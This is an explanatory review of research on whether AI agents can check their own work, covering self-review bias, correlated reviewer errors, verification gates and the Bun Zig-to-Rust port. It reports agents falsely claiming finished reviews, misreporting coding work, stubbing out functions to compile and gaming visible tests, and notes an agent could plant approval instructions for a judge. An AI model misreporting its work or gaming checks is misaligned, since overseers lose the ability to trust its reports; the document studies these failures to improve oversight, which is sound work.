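The older models usually got the middle of the task wrong by choosing a label for a stage they had already passed. Some of these mistakes may be due more to unclear labels than to misjudged progress. "Ready to act" applied only before the agent had changed anything, but an agent about to make its second change could easily choose it.

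Astra reported finished tasks as unfinished, which is the opposite of falsely claiming success. It may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved, which would be sensible. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also became too cautious at the end, so agents don't inevitably claim success too early.

Other agents stop before they have finished. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes research on embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body. In that research, systems that reached the goal about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success. Some, it reports, had reached the goal without recognising it, and others had declared success too early. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested five models on tasks of increasing size. As the workload grew about sixteenfold, the average share of goals completed fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. Agents also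 became more likely to stop with much of the work undone and many tool calls still available.

File reviews provide a clear test of whether agents know what they have left undone, because a log records which files they opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 current models five review tasks, such as checking a payment service before its release. All the files fitted into the models' context windows, but the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one distinctive line from it.

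In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed that it had reviewed everything. In another 27%, it didn't mention the gap, and it admitted skipping files in only 20%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The unread files probably explain much of this difference, but a user who believed the claim would have no reason to look for the missed faults.

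### False claims of completion in real projects

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real sessions between software developers and coding agents. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find cases where a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. Of the 16,118 cases, 22.6% involved an agent misreporting its own work, often by claiming success too early.

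Only 1,504 cases had a visible resolution. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0%, it corrected itself. The study included a case only if the developer had complained, so it would have missed most errors that an agent noticed and fixed first. The 3.0% is therefore not a self-correction rate for coding agents in general.

The overall rate of problems fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Part of that growth may reflect a shift toward command-line tools, where misreporting was more common and developers tend to hand over larger tasks. The increase wasn't statistically significant within either command-line tools or code editors alone.

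Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real sessions, whether or not a developer had complained, and compared each claim with the agent's records. Of these, 162 reports (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

They also examined 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a developer challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the agent had achieved. The agent had often done real work. In one case, it combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, which the tests couldn't detect, so the developer's request was still incomplete. Sorting out such a problem typically took three more messages from the developer and about six minutes of the agent's time.

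An agent's own records can reveal some of these errors. Yang and colleagues built a checker that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the record, claim by claim, looking for the kinds of error they had found earlier. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they just asked Astra whether the report contained any such claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, though Astra is a newer model and the task was different. A checker like this still depends on what the record contains. It could discover that an agent never ran a test, but couldn't tell from the files that a testimonial would reduce sign-ups.

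## Does a separate reviewer help if it is the same model?

Developers often have a second agent review the first one's work, even when both run on the same model. This usually changes several things at once, and each change can remove some faults but not others.

| Change | Fault it could remove | Fault it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | Leniency towards work in the model's own earlier turn | Gaps in the model's knowledge |
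| New instructions | Not checking, or checking the wrong things | Gaps in the model's knowledge |
| Different model | Gaps that the new model doesn't share | Gaps that both models share |

If a model wrongly believes that a library function returns a sorted list, a fresh copy told to be sceptical may read the code line by line and still approve it, because it holds the same belief. Running the code would expose the mistake, but by adding new evidence rather than a second opinion.

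### Anthropic's builder and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published an account by Prithvi Rajasekaran of agents that build whole applications over several hours. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* identifies him as an engineering lead. He had noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, so he divided the job among three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a builder wrote the code, and an evaluator tested it.

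Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agreed on what would count as finished. The builder reviewed its own work at the end of the stage. The evaluator used Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would. If the result fell below any of the evaluator's thresholds, the stage failed and the builder received a detailed list of faults.

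Separation alone didn't make the evaluator strict. In early runs, it found real problems, concluded they didn't matter, and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds, so some of the evaluator's standards came from a person. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make a builder critical of its own work.

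The blog post *anthropic agent harness design* gives the time and cost of the two game-maker runs below.

| Task and agents | Model | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, one agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 | Game didn't respond to input |
| Game maker, three agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 | Playable, with rough edges |
| Music program, three agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 hours | $124 | Core parts worked, some features missing |

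With the newer Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the separate stages and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. He concluded that the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks the model could already do reliably, but still useful on harder ones. In the music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing.

These are a developer's case reports, with one run of each design and no controlled comparison. The three-agent system also had a planner, and its budget would have paid for about 22 attempts by the single agent. We therefore can't tell how much the evaluator helped, or how much of that help came from operating the application. Being able to operate it probably mattered a lot, since the strong judge in Park and Choi's experiment could only read files and kept several harmful changes.

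### What does a fresh conversation change?

*Cross-Context Review* more directly tested the effect of switching to a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 samples in total of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and then reviewed them under four conditions.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
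| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| New conversation, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| New conversation, with only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% |

The fresh reviewer that saw only the work found no more errors than the first review in the original conversation, but it raised fewer apparent false alarms. On F1, a score that combines both measures, it scored 28.6% and the first review scored 27.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. It clearly beat a second review in the same conversation, which scored 21.7%.

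An earlier version of the paper reported a significant advantage over the first review too. That advantage was no longer significant after the author excluded one run of same-conversation reviews because he couldn't confirm that its records were unedited model output. More rounds of fresh review may not help. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), by the same author, reported that a second round added false alarms without finding more errors.

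A new conversation can also remove information the reviewer needs. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, studied a Google method in which agents review a design without seeing the conversation that produced it. Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 software design documents and had the same Claude Opus model review them in new sessions. Some reviewers received only the document, and others also received a scripted design conversation, presented as their own earlier exchange.

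| Defect | Found with document only | Found with conversation too |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the document | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| An agreed decision missing from the document | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| Conflict with something agreed only in conversation | 0.2% | 98.3% |

In one case, the developer had asked for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design specified five minutes. A reviewer without the conversation has no reason to object. (Farrag selected such conflicts so that a reader of the document alone would miss them, so the 0.2% isn't a finding.)

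Seeing the conversation didn't make Farrag's reviewer noticeably worse at finding visible defects, whereas Khullar and colleagues found a self-attribution bias when models rated patches in their own earlier turn. The results may differ because other sessions had written Farrag's conversation and planted the defects, so the reviewer wasn't judging its own mistakes. It also had instructions to look for defects, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating.

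The exact instructions affected detection less than the missing information did. When Farrag removed the list of defect types from the request, detection of visible defects fell from 88.4% to 84.4%, while detection of missing decisions stayed at about 63%. Google's five-stage review found 44.9% of the planted defects, compared with 50.4% for a single review, and took five times as long. Three language models decided which defects each review had found, and no humans labelled the results independently.

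Repeating the review didn't make up for the missing information. In 140 cases where two reviews of the document alone had missed an omitted decision, a third such review found it in 11, while a reviewer given the conversation found it in 121.

### Errors that both copies make

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models miss their own errors when they review answers in a fresh conversation. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged answers without knowing which model had written them. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

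All six models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a judge that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

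When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the question again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time, so the judges weren't just agreeing with the answer they were shown. Jin and colleagues also fed the verdicts back to the model for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and approved after the last round, and only 1.5% to 5.9% became right.

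A different checking procedure helped somewhat. The model compared its answer with a rival answer and identified a visible feature that would distinguish them. A fresh copy of the model then checked for that feature without being shown either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the correctly accepted ones. The models could therefore detect some of the evidence they needed but hadn't checked for it.

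### The gap between producing and selecting a right answer

A model may have a correct solution among several attempts and fail to choose it. Jain measured this gap on 86 AIME competition problems in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each problem, then chose one using its own judgement. At least one solution was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model chose a right one on only 36 (41.9%).

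Selection still helped. Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of the improvement possible with eight attempts, which implies that a typical single attempt was right about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. The stronger generator had the larger gap in percentage points, but two models aren't enough to show that the gap grows with capability.

An outside verifier helped only if it was at least as capable as the generator. A stronger model from another family raised the share of correct selections by 3.5 points, or three of the 86 problems, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, or two problems. Chance could explain both changes.

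*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence from 37 models and nine sets of tasks. It measures verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the solver's original accuracy. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 73% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 points. If the verifier instead accepts 32 of the wrong answers, the gain is only about three points.

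Lu and colleagues found that gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the verifier came from another model family. The more a verifier's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Reasoning models gained very little from checking themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Gains were larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual questions, much as Stav and colleagues found for self-review.

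*Mind the Gap* (2024) found that, with a suitable checking method, models trained with more computing power gained relatively more from verifying themselves. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to that study's use of older models, and the older models they tested also showed larger gains.

A model may miss its own mistakes because they are hard to detect, as well as because of self-preference. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at rejecting mistakes in its own mathematics, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's mistakes.

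### Voting and debate among copies

Copies of a model can also vote on an answer, or debate it by reading one another's answers and revising their own. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two methods with five copies of a model on seven tests.

| Model | One copy | Best debate design | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

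Most of the benefit came from having several answers. For Qwen, voting's lead over debate came entirely from the arithmetic test, where voting reached 99% and the best overall debate design reached 76%. On the other six tests, both averaged about 73%. Extending the same debate design from two rounds to five lowered Qwen's average to 70.5%.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each copy treats the answers it reads as votes and adds them to its existing beliefs. If every copy has a 60% chance of being right, the answers it reads are also right 60% of the time. Reading them may change a copy's mind on a particular question, but its expected belief in the right answer stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

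This model leaves out the possibility that a copy recognises a better argument. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat voting under certain conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that debate should help if copies give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more often right. The theories therefore disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones.

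Voting among copies of the same model reduces chance errors but makes shared ones more likely to prevail. Suppose a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. A vote among five copies is right 68% of the time if each copy has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

### How much does a second reviewer add?

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss exactly the same errors, both will miss 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between, the share that both miss is:

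m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here m is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, measured average correlations of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If two reviewers with those correlations each missed 30% of errors, both would miss about 20% of errors if they came from the same family and about 16% if they came from different families. A different family helps, but the result is still well above the 9% expected if their misses were independent.

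Large panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli estimates that the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, using the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The study counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some shared errors may be cases where the models read the sentences differently from most people.

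More accurate models may be more likely to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company.

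In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested a second model on the 30 pieces of work from *Cross-Context Review*. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, not significantly fewer than the 82 found by the mixed pair. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer as well as a different model. Reviews by the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude's reviews of its own work.

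The mixed pair still missed 65 errors. If Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54.

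## What must an outside signal supply to keep errors from accumulating?

Reviewers that run on similar models miss many of the same errors, so an agent eventually needs information from another source. A failing test can show that a program is wrong, and an error message with a line number can also show where the fault is. Requiring tests to pass before a change joins the main program keeps a faulty version out. A signal that works well for detecting errors, locating them or blocking them may not help with the other two.

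### Is a bare verdict enough?

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds: Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Game of 24 is an arithmetic puzzle. Graph colouring requires choosing a colour for every point in a network so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld requires a plan for rearranging stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names disguised.

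GPT-4 proposed a solution and a checker accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, GPT-4 tried again with all its earlier attempts and the criticisms in its context, for up to 15 rounds. The checker was either GPT-4 itself or a sound verifier, a program that applies the rules of the task and never gives a wrong verdict. A sound verifier can check a graph colouring without an answer key, by comparing the colours at the two ends of each connection, so a developer could use one on new problems.

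| Task | First answer | GPT-4 as checker | Verifier's verdict only | Verifier names the first error | Verifier picks from 15 separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

For the last column, GPT-4 received the original question each time, without its earlier attempts. On two tasks, it did about as well without criticism as with it. On every task except Blocksworld, making 25 separate attempts beat every version that received feedback. The gain came from the verifier's ability to recognise a right answer. Repetition alone doesn't explain it, because choosing the most common of 15 answers left accuracy within two points of the first answer.

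GPT-4 rarely recognised correct answers in two of the tasks, rejecting 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still called it wrong. When GPT-4 rejected a correct answer, the loop discarded it and continued, often ending with a worse one.

These results come from a model that could barely do most of the tasks. In 2026 tests by Stav and colleagues, newer models almost never abandoned a right answer to a SAT puzzle, and such answers are as easy to check as a graph colouring. Developers may therefore need a separate verifier for fewer puzzles than in 2024. The earlier experiment still shows how much a reliable yes-or-no signal can help a model that sometimes produces a right answer by itself.

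### When does it help to know where the error is?

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues studied finding a mistake separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle. People marked the first wrong step in the solutions to four kinds, with almost perfect agreement, and a program marked it for the fifth. Five language models then tried to find the same step. The best, GPT-4, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, 52.9% of the time.

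PaLM 2 then received the true location of the mistake. It kept the steps before the mistake, wrote a different version of the wrong step, and continued from there. As a control, it did the same from a randomly chosen step. The last column below gives the break-even accuracy, c/(c + γ).

| Task | Errors corrected, random step | Errors corrected, true location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Break-even accuracy, true location |
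|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 11.8% | 23.5% | 11.1% | 68% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 20.4% | 43.9% | 6.7% | 87% |
| Logical deduction | 21.6% | 36.9% | 11.4% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 10.6% | 18.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Closing brackets | 5.2% | 18.1% | 6.8% | 73% |

Knowing the location of an error made PaLM 2 between 1.7 and 3.5 times as likely to correct it. Most wrong answers still stayed wrong, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the result when it says that models can correct their errors. PaLM 2 also spoiled some right answers, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right result. Most tasks had only 45 right answers, so the rates at which it spoiled them are rough. Tyen and colleagues point out that on the swapped-objects task, the procedure would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower a starting accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

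They also simulated less reliable locators. For most tasks, the correction rate exceeded the corruption rate once the locator was right 60–70% of the time. When the two rates are equal, a model breaks even only if half its original answers were right, so a more accurate model would need a better locator. They also trained a small model to find mistakes, and it was right 6% to 38% of the time. It beat a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks but fell well short of the 60–70% that most tasks needed in the simulation.

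Newer models still had trouble finding errors two years later. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to identify the first wrong step in a student's solution to a mathematics problem, even when they were given a correct solution. Having a correct solution evidently doesn't make the error easy to find, since the student may have taken a different approach.

Stechly's results seem to conflict with Tyen's, because naming the first error made little difference in three of the four planning and puzzle tasks. The exception, Blocksworld, helps to reconcile them. Naming the first action that couldn't be carried out raised success there from 60% to 87%. GPT-4 could keep the actions before it and replan the rest. In graph colouring, changing one point to fix a conflict can create another conflict elsewhere, so knowing where the error is helps less. Listing every error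 was no better than naming the first one in the three tasks where Stechly and colleagues tried it.

Locating an error precisely helps only if the model can fix it. Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic as Blocksworld but unfamiliar names, and the verifier's messages were equally precise in both. Yet in Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4's success rate went from 10% when it was told only whether its plan was correct to 8% when it was also told the first error. GPT-4 apparently needed the familiar names to use the information.

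Tools can show both whether an answer is wrong and where the error is. Kamoi and colleagues conclude in their survey that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback is available, and they list code interpreters, proof assistants and search engines among the sources. These sources differ in reliability, since a search engine can return a page with false information, while a proof assistant accepts only proofs that follow its rules. The survey also covers CRITIC, a system by Gou and colleagues in which a model uses tools to criticize its answers. According to Stechly and colleagues, the CRITIC team were the first to notice that a model's own critique can do worse than sound verification.

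### When is it safe to keep a change?

A gate can make mistakes and still be useful. Suppose a share g of an agent's proposed changes helps, and every change either adds or subtracts the same amount. The gate accepts a share A of the good changes and a share B of the bad ones. Each proposed change then adds, on average, gA − (1 − g)B units. This is positive when:

A / B > (1 − g) / g

The gate must accept more good changes than bad ones. If half the proposed changes are good, it need only be slightly more likely to accept a good change than a bad one. If only one in ten is good, it must be more than nine times as likely.

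In Park and Choi's sign-up page experiment, each gate screened eight good changes and ten bad ones. To let through more good changes than bad, a gate had to accept good changes at more than 1.25 times (10/8) the rate at which it accepted bad ones. The strong judge accepted five of the eight good changes and four of the ten bad ones, a ratio of about 1.6. The agent's own verdict accepted everything, so its ratio was 1. By this measure, the judge was only just worth having, because it let through one more good change than bad.

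The formula also predicts that the self-judging agent should have made the page worse, yet sign-ups more than doubled. The assumption of equal sizes fails here. In the run described earlier, the six changes were worth +14, +48, +9, −6, −1 and −6 sign-ups, so accepting all of them was a good bargain. If good changes gain G on average and bad ones lose L, the condition becomes:

A / B > (1 − g)L / gG

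Half the changes in that run were good, with an average gain of about 24 and an average loss of about 4, so the ratio needed to be only 0.18. But in the last three cycles no change was good, so accepting any of them did harm. An agent tends to make the obvious improvements first, so g, the share of changes that are good, falls as the work goes on. If gains and losses are equal in size, the strong judge's ratio of 1.6 is enough only while at least 39% of changes help. A gate that passes a test in the first week may therefore be far too lenient by the tenth.

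The gate must also be stricter when a bad change can cause a large loss. If 99 of every 100 changes help but the other does 1,000 times as much harm as a helpful change does good, the gate must accept helpful changes at more than 10 times the rate it accepts harmful ones. An agent that can delete a customer database therefore needs a stricter gate than one that edits headlines, even if it rarely makes mistakes.

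The condition also assumes that rejecting a change restores the version before it. Stechly's loop didn't do this, which is why GPT-4's false rejections did so much harm. If the earlier version is restored, wrongly rejecting a good change wastes the work but doesn't make the result worse.

### How often must the agent check?

A gate that inspects every change may be too slow or expensive, so developers often check at intervals. Errors can multiply in the meantime, because the agent copies a wrong value or builds on a faulty function. Suppose each standing error produces r new ones per step, and a check every k steps removes a share d of all errors. From just after one check to just after the next, the number of errors changes by a factor of:

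(1 − d)(1 + r)ᵏ

If this factor is below 1, the errors stay bounded. If it is above 1, they grow without limit however long the checks continue. The longest safe interval is therefore:

k < ln(1/(1 − d)) / ln(1 + r)

With r = 0.01 and d = 0.5, a check is needed at least every 69 steps. A check that removes 90% of errors would be needed only every 231 steps, while one that removes 20% would be needed every 22.

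Staying just inside the limit isn't good enough, because agents also make fresh mistakes. If one new error appears every ten steps on top of those that existing errors produce, the number left after each check eventually settles at these levels:

| Steps between checks | Errors left after each check |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 18 |
| 65 | 100 |
| 70 | Grows without limit |

The gate condition and this formula are illustrations, and the values of r and d are invented. Real errors don't all multiply at the same rate. In Serval's counting experiment, one wrong number affected every later line, but the model made no further arithmetic mistakes. A false rule in a shared memory, by contrast, could mislead many agents at once.

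Checks don't remove a random share of errors either. A test suite that covers half of a program may find every error in that half and none in the other. For the errors it can't detect, d is zero, so running the same tests more often doesn't help, and the developer has to add a check that can detect them.

### What if the signal is late or noisy?

Some results take a long time to arrive. An agent that makes one change an hour and waits two weeks for sales figures will have made another 336 changes by then. At r = 0.01, a single error would have grown into about 28. The figures may also reveal a problem without giving much indication of which change caused it. The agent can make fewer changes while it waits, or test them on separate groups of users. It should also keep its old versions, since going back to one from before an error removes the error and everything built on it.

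Noise in the signal makes the gate less reliable. Park and Choi simulated sign-ups without noise, and warn that on a live site a gate that accepts any rise would reject some true improvements. Suppose a page gets about 100 sign-ups a week and chance typically moves that number by ten. The difference between two weeks then typically varies by about 14. If good changes add five sign-ups a week and bad ones remove five, a gate that keeps every change followed by a rise will accept 64% of the good changes and 36% of the bad ones.

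That ratio of 1.8 would be enough if 44% of changes helped, as in the experiment. If only a quarter helped, the ratio would have to be 3, so at 1.8 the page would slowly get worse even though every change had passed an outside measurement. Comparing four-week periods would raise the ratio to about 3.2. Requiring a rise of more than 14 sign-ups in a single week would raise it to about 2.9, but also reject roughly three-quarters of the good changes. A noisy measurement can still make a good gate, but the gate will take longer or miss improvements.

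### What if the signal is narrow or open to gaming?

An accurate signal can still leave out something that matters, as the sign-up counter did when the agent removed email verification. Park and Choi add that a gate that accepts only changes that raise sign-ups will also reject useful maintenance that leaves them unchanged, and any plan that has to make things worse temporarily. They suggest applying this gate only after results have been flat for a while, though they didn't test this.

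An agent may also find a way to get a good score without doing the work. To prevent this, Park and Choi put the agent and the visitor simulator on networks with no connection between them. Before each run, they confirmed that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string from the simulator's side, and after every cycle they searched its output for the string, which never appeared. Such a barrier stops the agent from faking the score, but over a long enough run, an agent that sees its exact score after each change could still work out the scoring formula and optimize only for that.

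If a judge reads the agent's files, the agent could also plant instructions in them to approve the work, though Park and Choi didn't observe this. Returning only "accepted" or "rejected" would at least slow down an agent trying to learn the formula, and doing so had little downside in their experiment.

Hidden tests are another common defence. According to Park and Choi, *SpecBench* (2026) found that coding agents passed more of the tests they could see than of the hidden ones, and that the gap grew steeply with task length. Park and Choi also describe *EvilGenie* (2025), which found that a language model was very good at spotting such cheating in code and that hidden tests added little. The two results are compatible because a reader can recognise code that returns the expected answer without calculating it, but may miss code that calculates its answers correctly only for the tested cases.

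### Which checks governed the Bun port?

In one large case, agents had strong outside signals while translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code. The work ran from 3 to 14 May 2026, and he published the account in July. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the model use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude.

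The agents began by translating all 1,448 files without compiling any of them. For every change, two fresh copies of Claude looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The two reviewers saw the changed code but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They found real bugs, including one in code that compiled and looked plausible but released a block of memory while another component was still using it.

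By the time the agents had written all the code, two reviewers had examined every line, but none of it worked. The Rust compiler then detected about 16,000 errors and located them by file, and the agents fixed them in parallel. Some agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which compiled but didn't do the work. Sumner noticed long comments justifying such workarounds and told the reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

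Bun's existing tests determined when the port was ready. They were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions. On one platform, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. In the first full run on the test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 failed. Sumner merged the new version only after every test had passed on all six platforms. No one had deleted or skipped a test, and he checked that the tests were running. The developer Willison (2026) says the language-independent test suite was crucial in making the port possible.

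The compiler, the tests and Sumner's own monitoring all mattered, but the tests came closest to serving as a gate. The reviewers could approve code that didn't work, and the compiler could accept empty functions, but a function that did nothing would fail a test of what it was supposed to do.

The agents' long stretch without compiling worked because errors had little chance to multiply, though it looks reckless by the checking formula. Each agent translated from the original Zig file, which stayed fixed, and didn't build on another agent's translation. An error in the shared translation guide could have spread to every file, and Sumner took much more care with the guide. He spent three hours working it out with Claude, had other copies of Claude look for flaws in it, read it himself, and tried it on three files before starting on the rest.

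The tests missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, the agents put a necessary operation inside a check that Rust removes from release versions, so the feature worked in development and broke for users. In another, an agent left in a value that a code comment described as a stand-in, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Neither the reviewers nor the tests caught the mistake, and real projects reached the limit.

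The new version has at least held up under heavy use. Anthropic has shipped it in Claude Code since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own installation. After the merge, Bun's developers added continuous fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of unusual inputs to find crashes. By July, the fuzzing had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes, so it was detecting faults that the original tests didn't cover.

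### What can replace a test when no cheap one exists?

The Bun agents had an unusually clear goal, since the new program only had to behave like the old one. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati argues that many claims of successful self-verification come from tasks that rest on tacit knowledge, where no one can write a sound verifier. On such tasks, a language model can easily seem as good a critic as any, because nothing exposes its mistakes.

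Even for these tasks, parts of the work may be checkable. For example, a program can confirm that a report's quotations appear in the sources and that its totals add up, even though it can't decide whether the report is insightful. Stechly and colleagues expect real applications to combine several partial critics, each judging only the criteria it has access to. Qualities that no critic tests could still get worse, so the developer needs some way to measure them.

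People can provide that measurement, though rarely for every change. Suppose a person inspects 5% of an agent's work and removes 90% of the errors in that sample. This removes only 4.5% of all errors, and with r = 0.01, the person would have to repeat the inspection every four steps to keep the total bounded. Spot checks are more useful for measuring the gate. If people judge a random sample of both accepted and rejected changes, they can estimate g, A and B, and check whether the automatic judge accepts more good changes than bad.

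In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, readers' ratings showed that the GPT-3.5 judge's scores were inflated. With a few dozen such ratings, a developer could estimate how many rounds to run before the judge's scores stopped being useful. The developer would need new ratings when the model or the type of essay changed.
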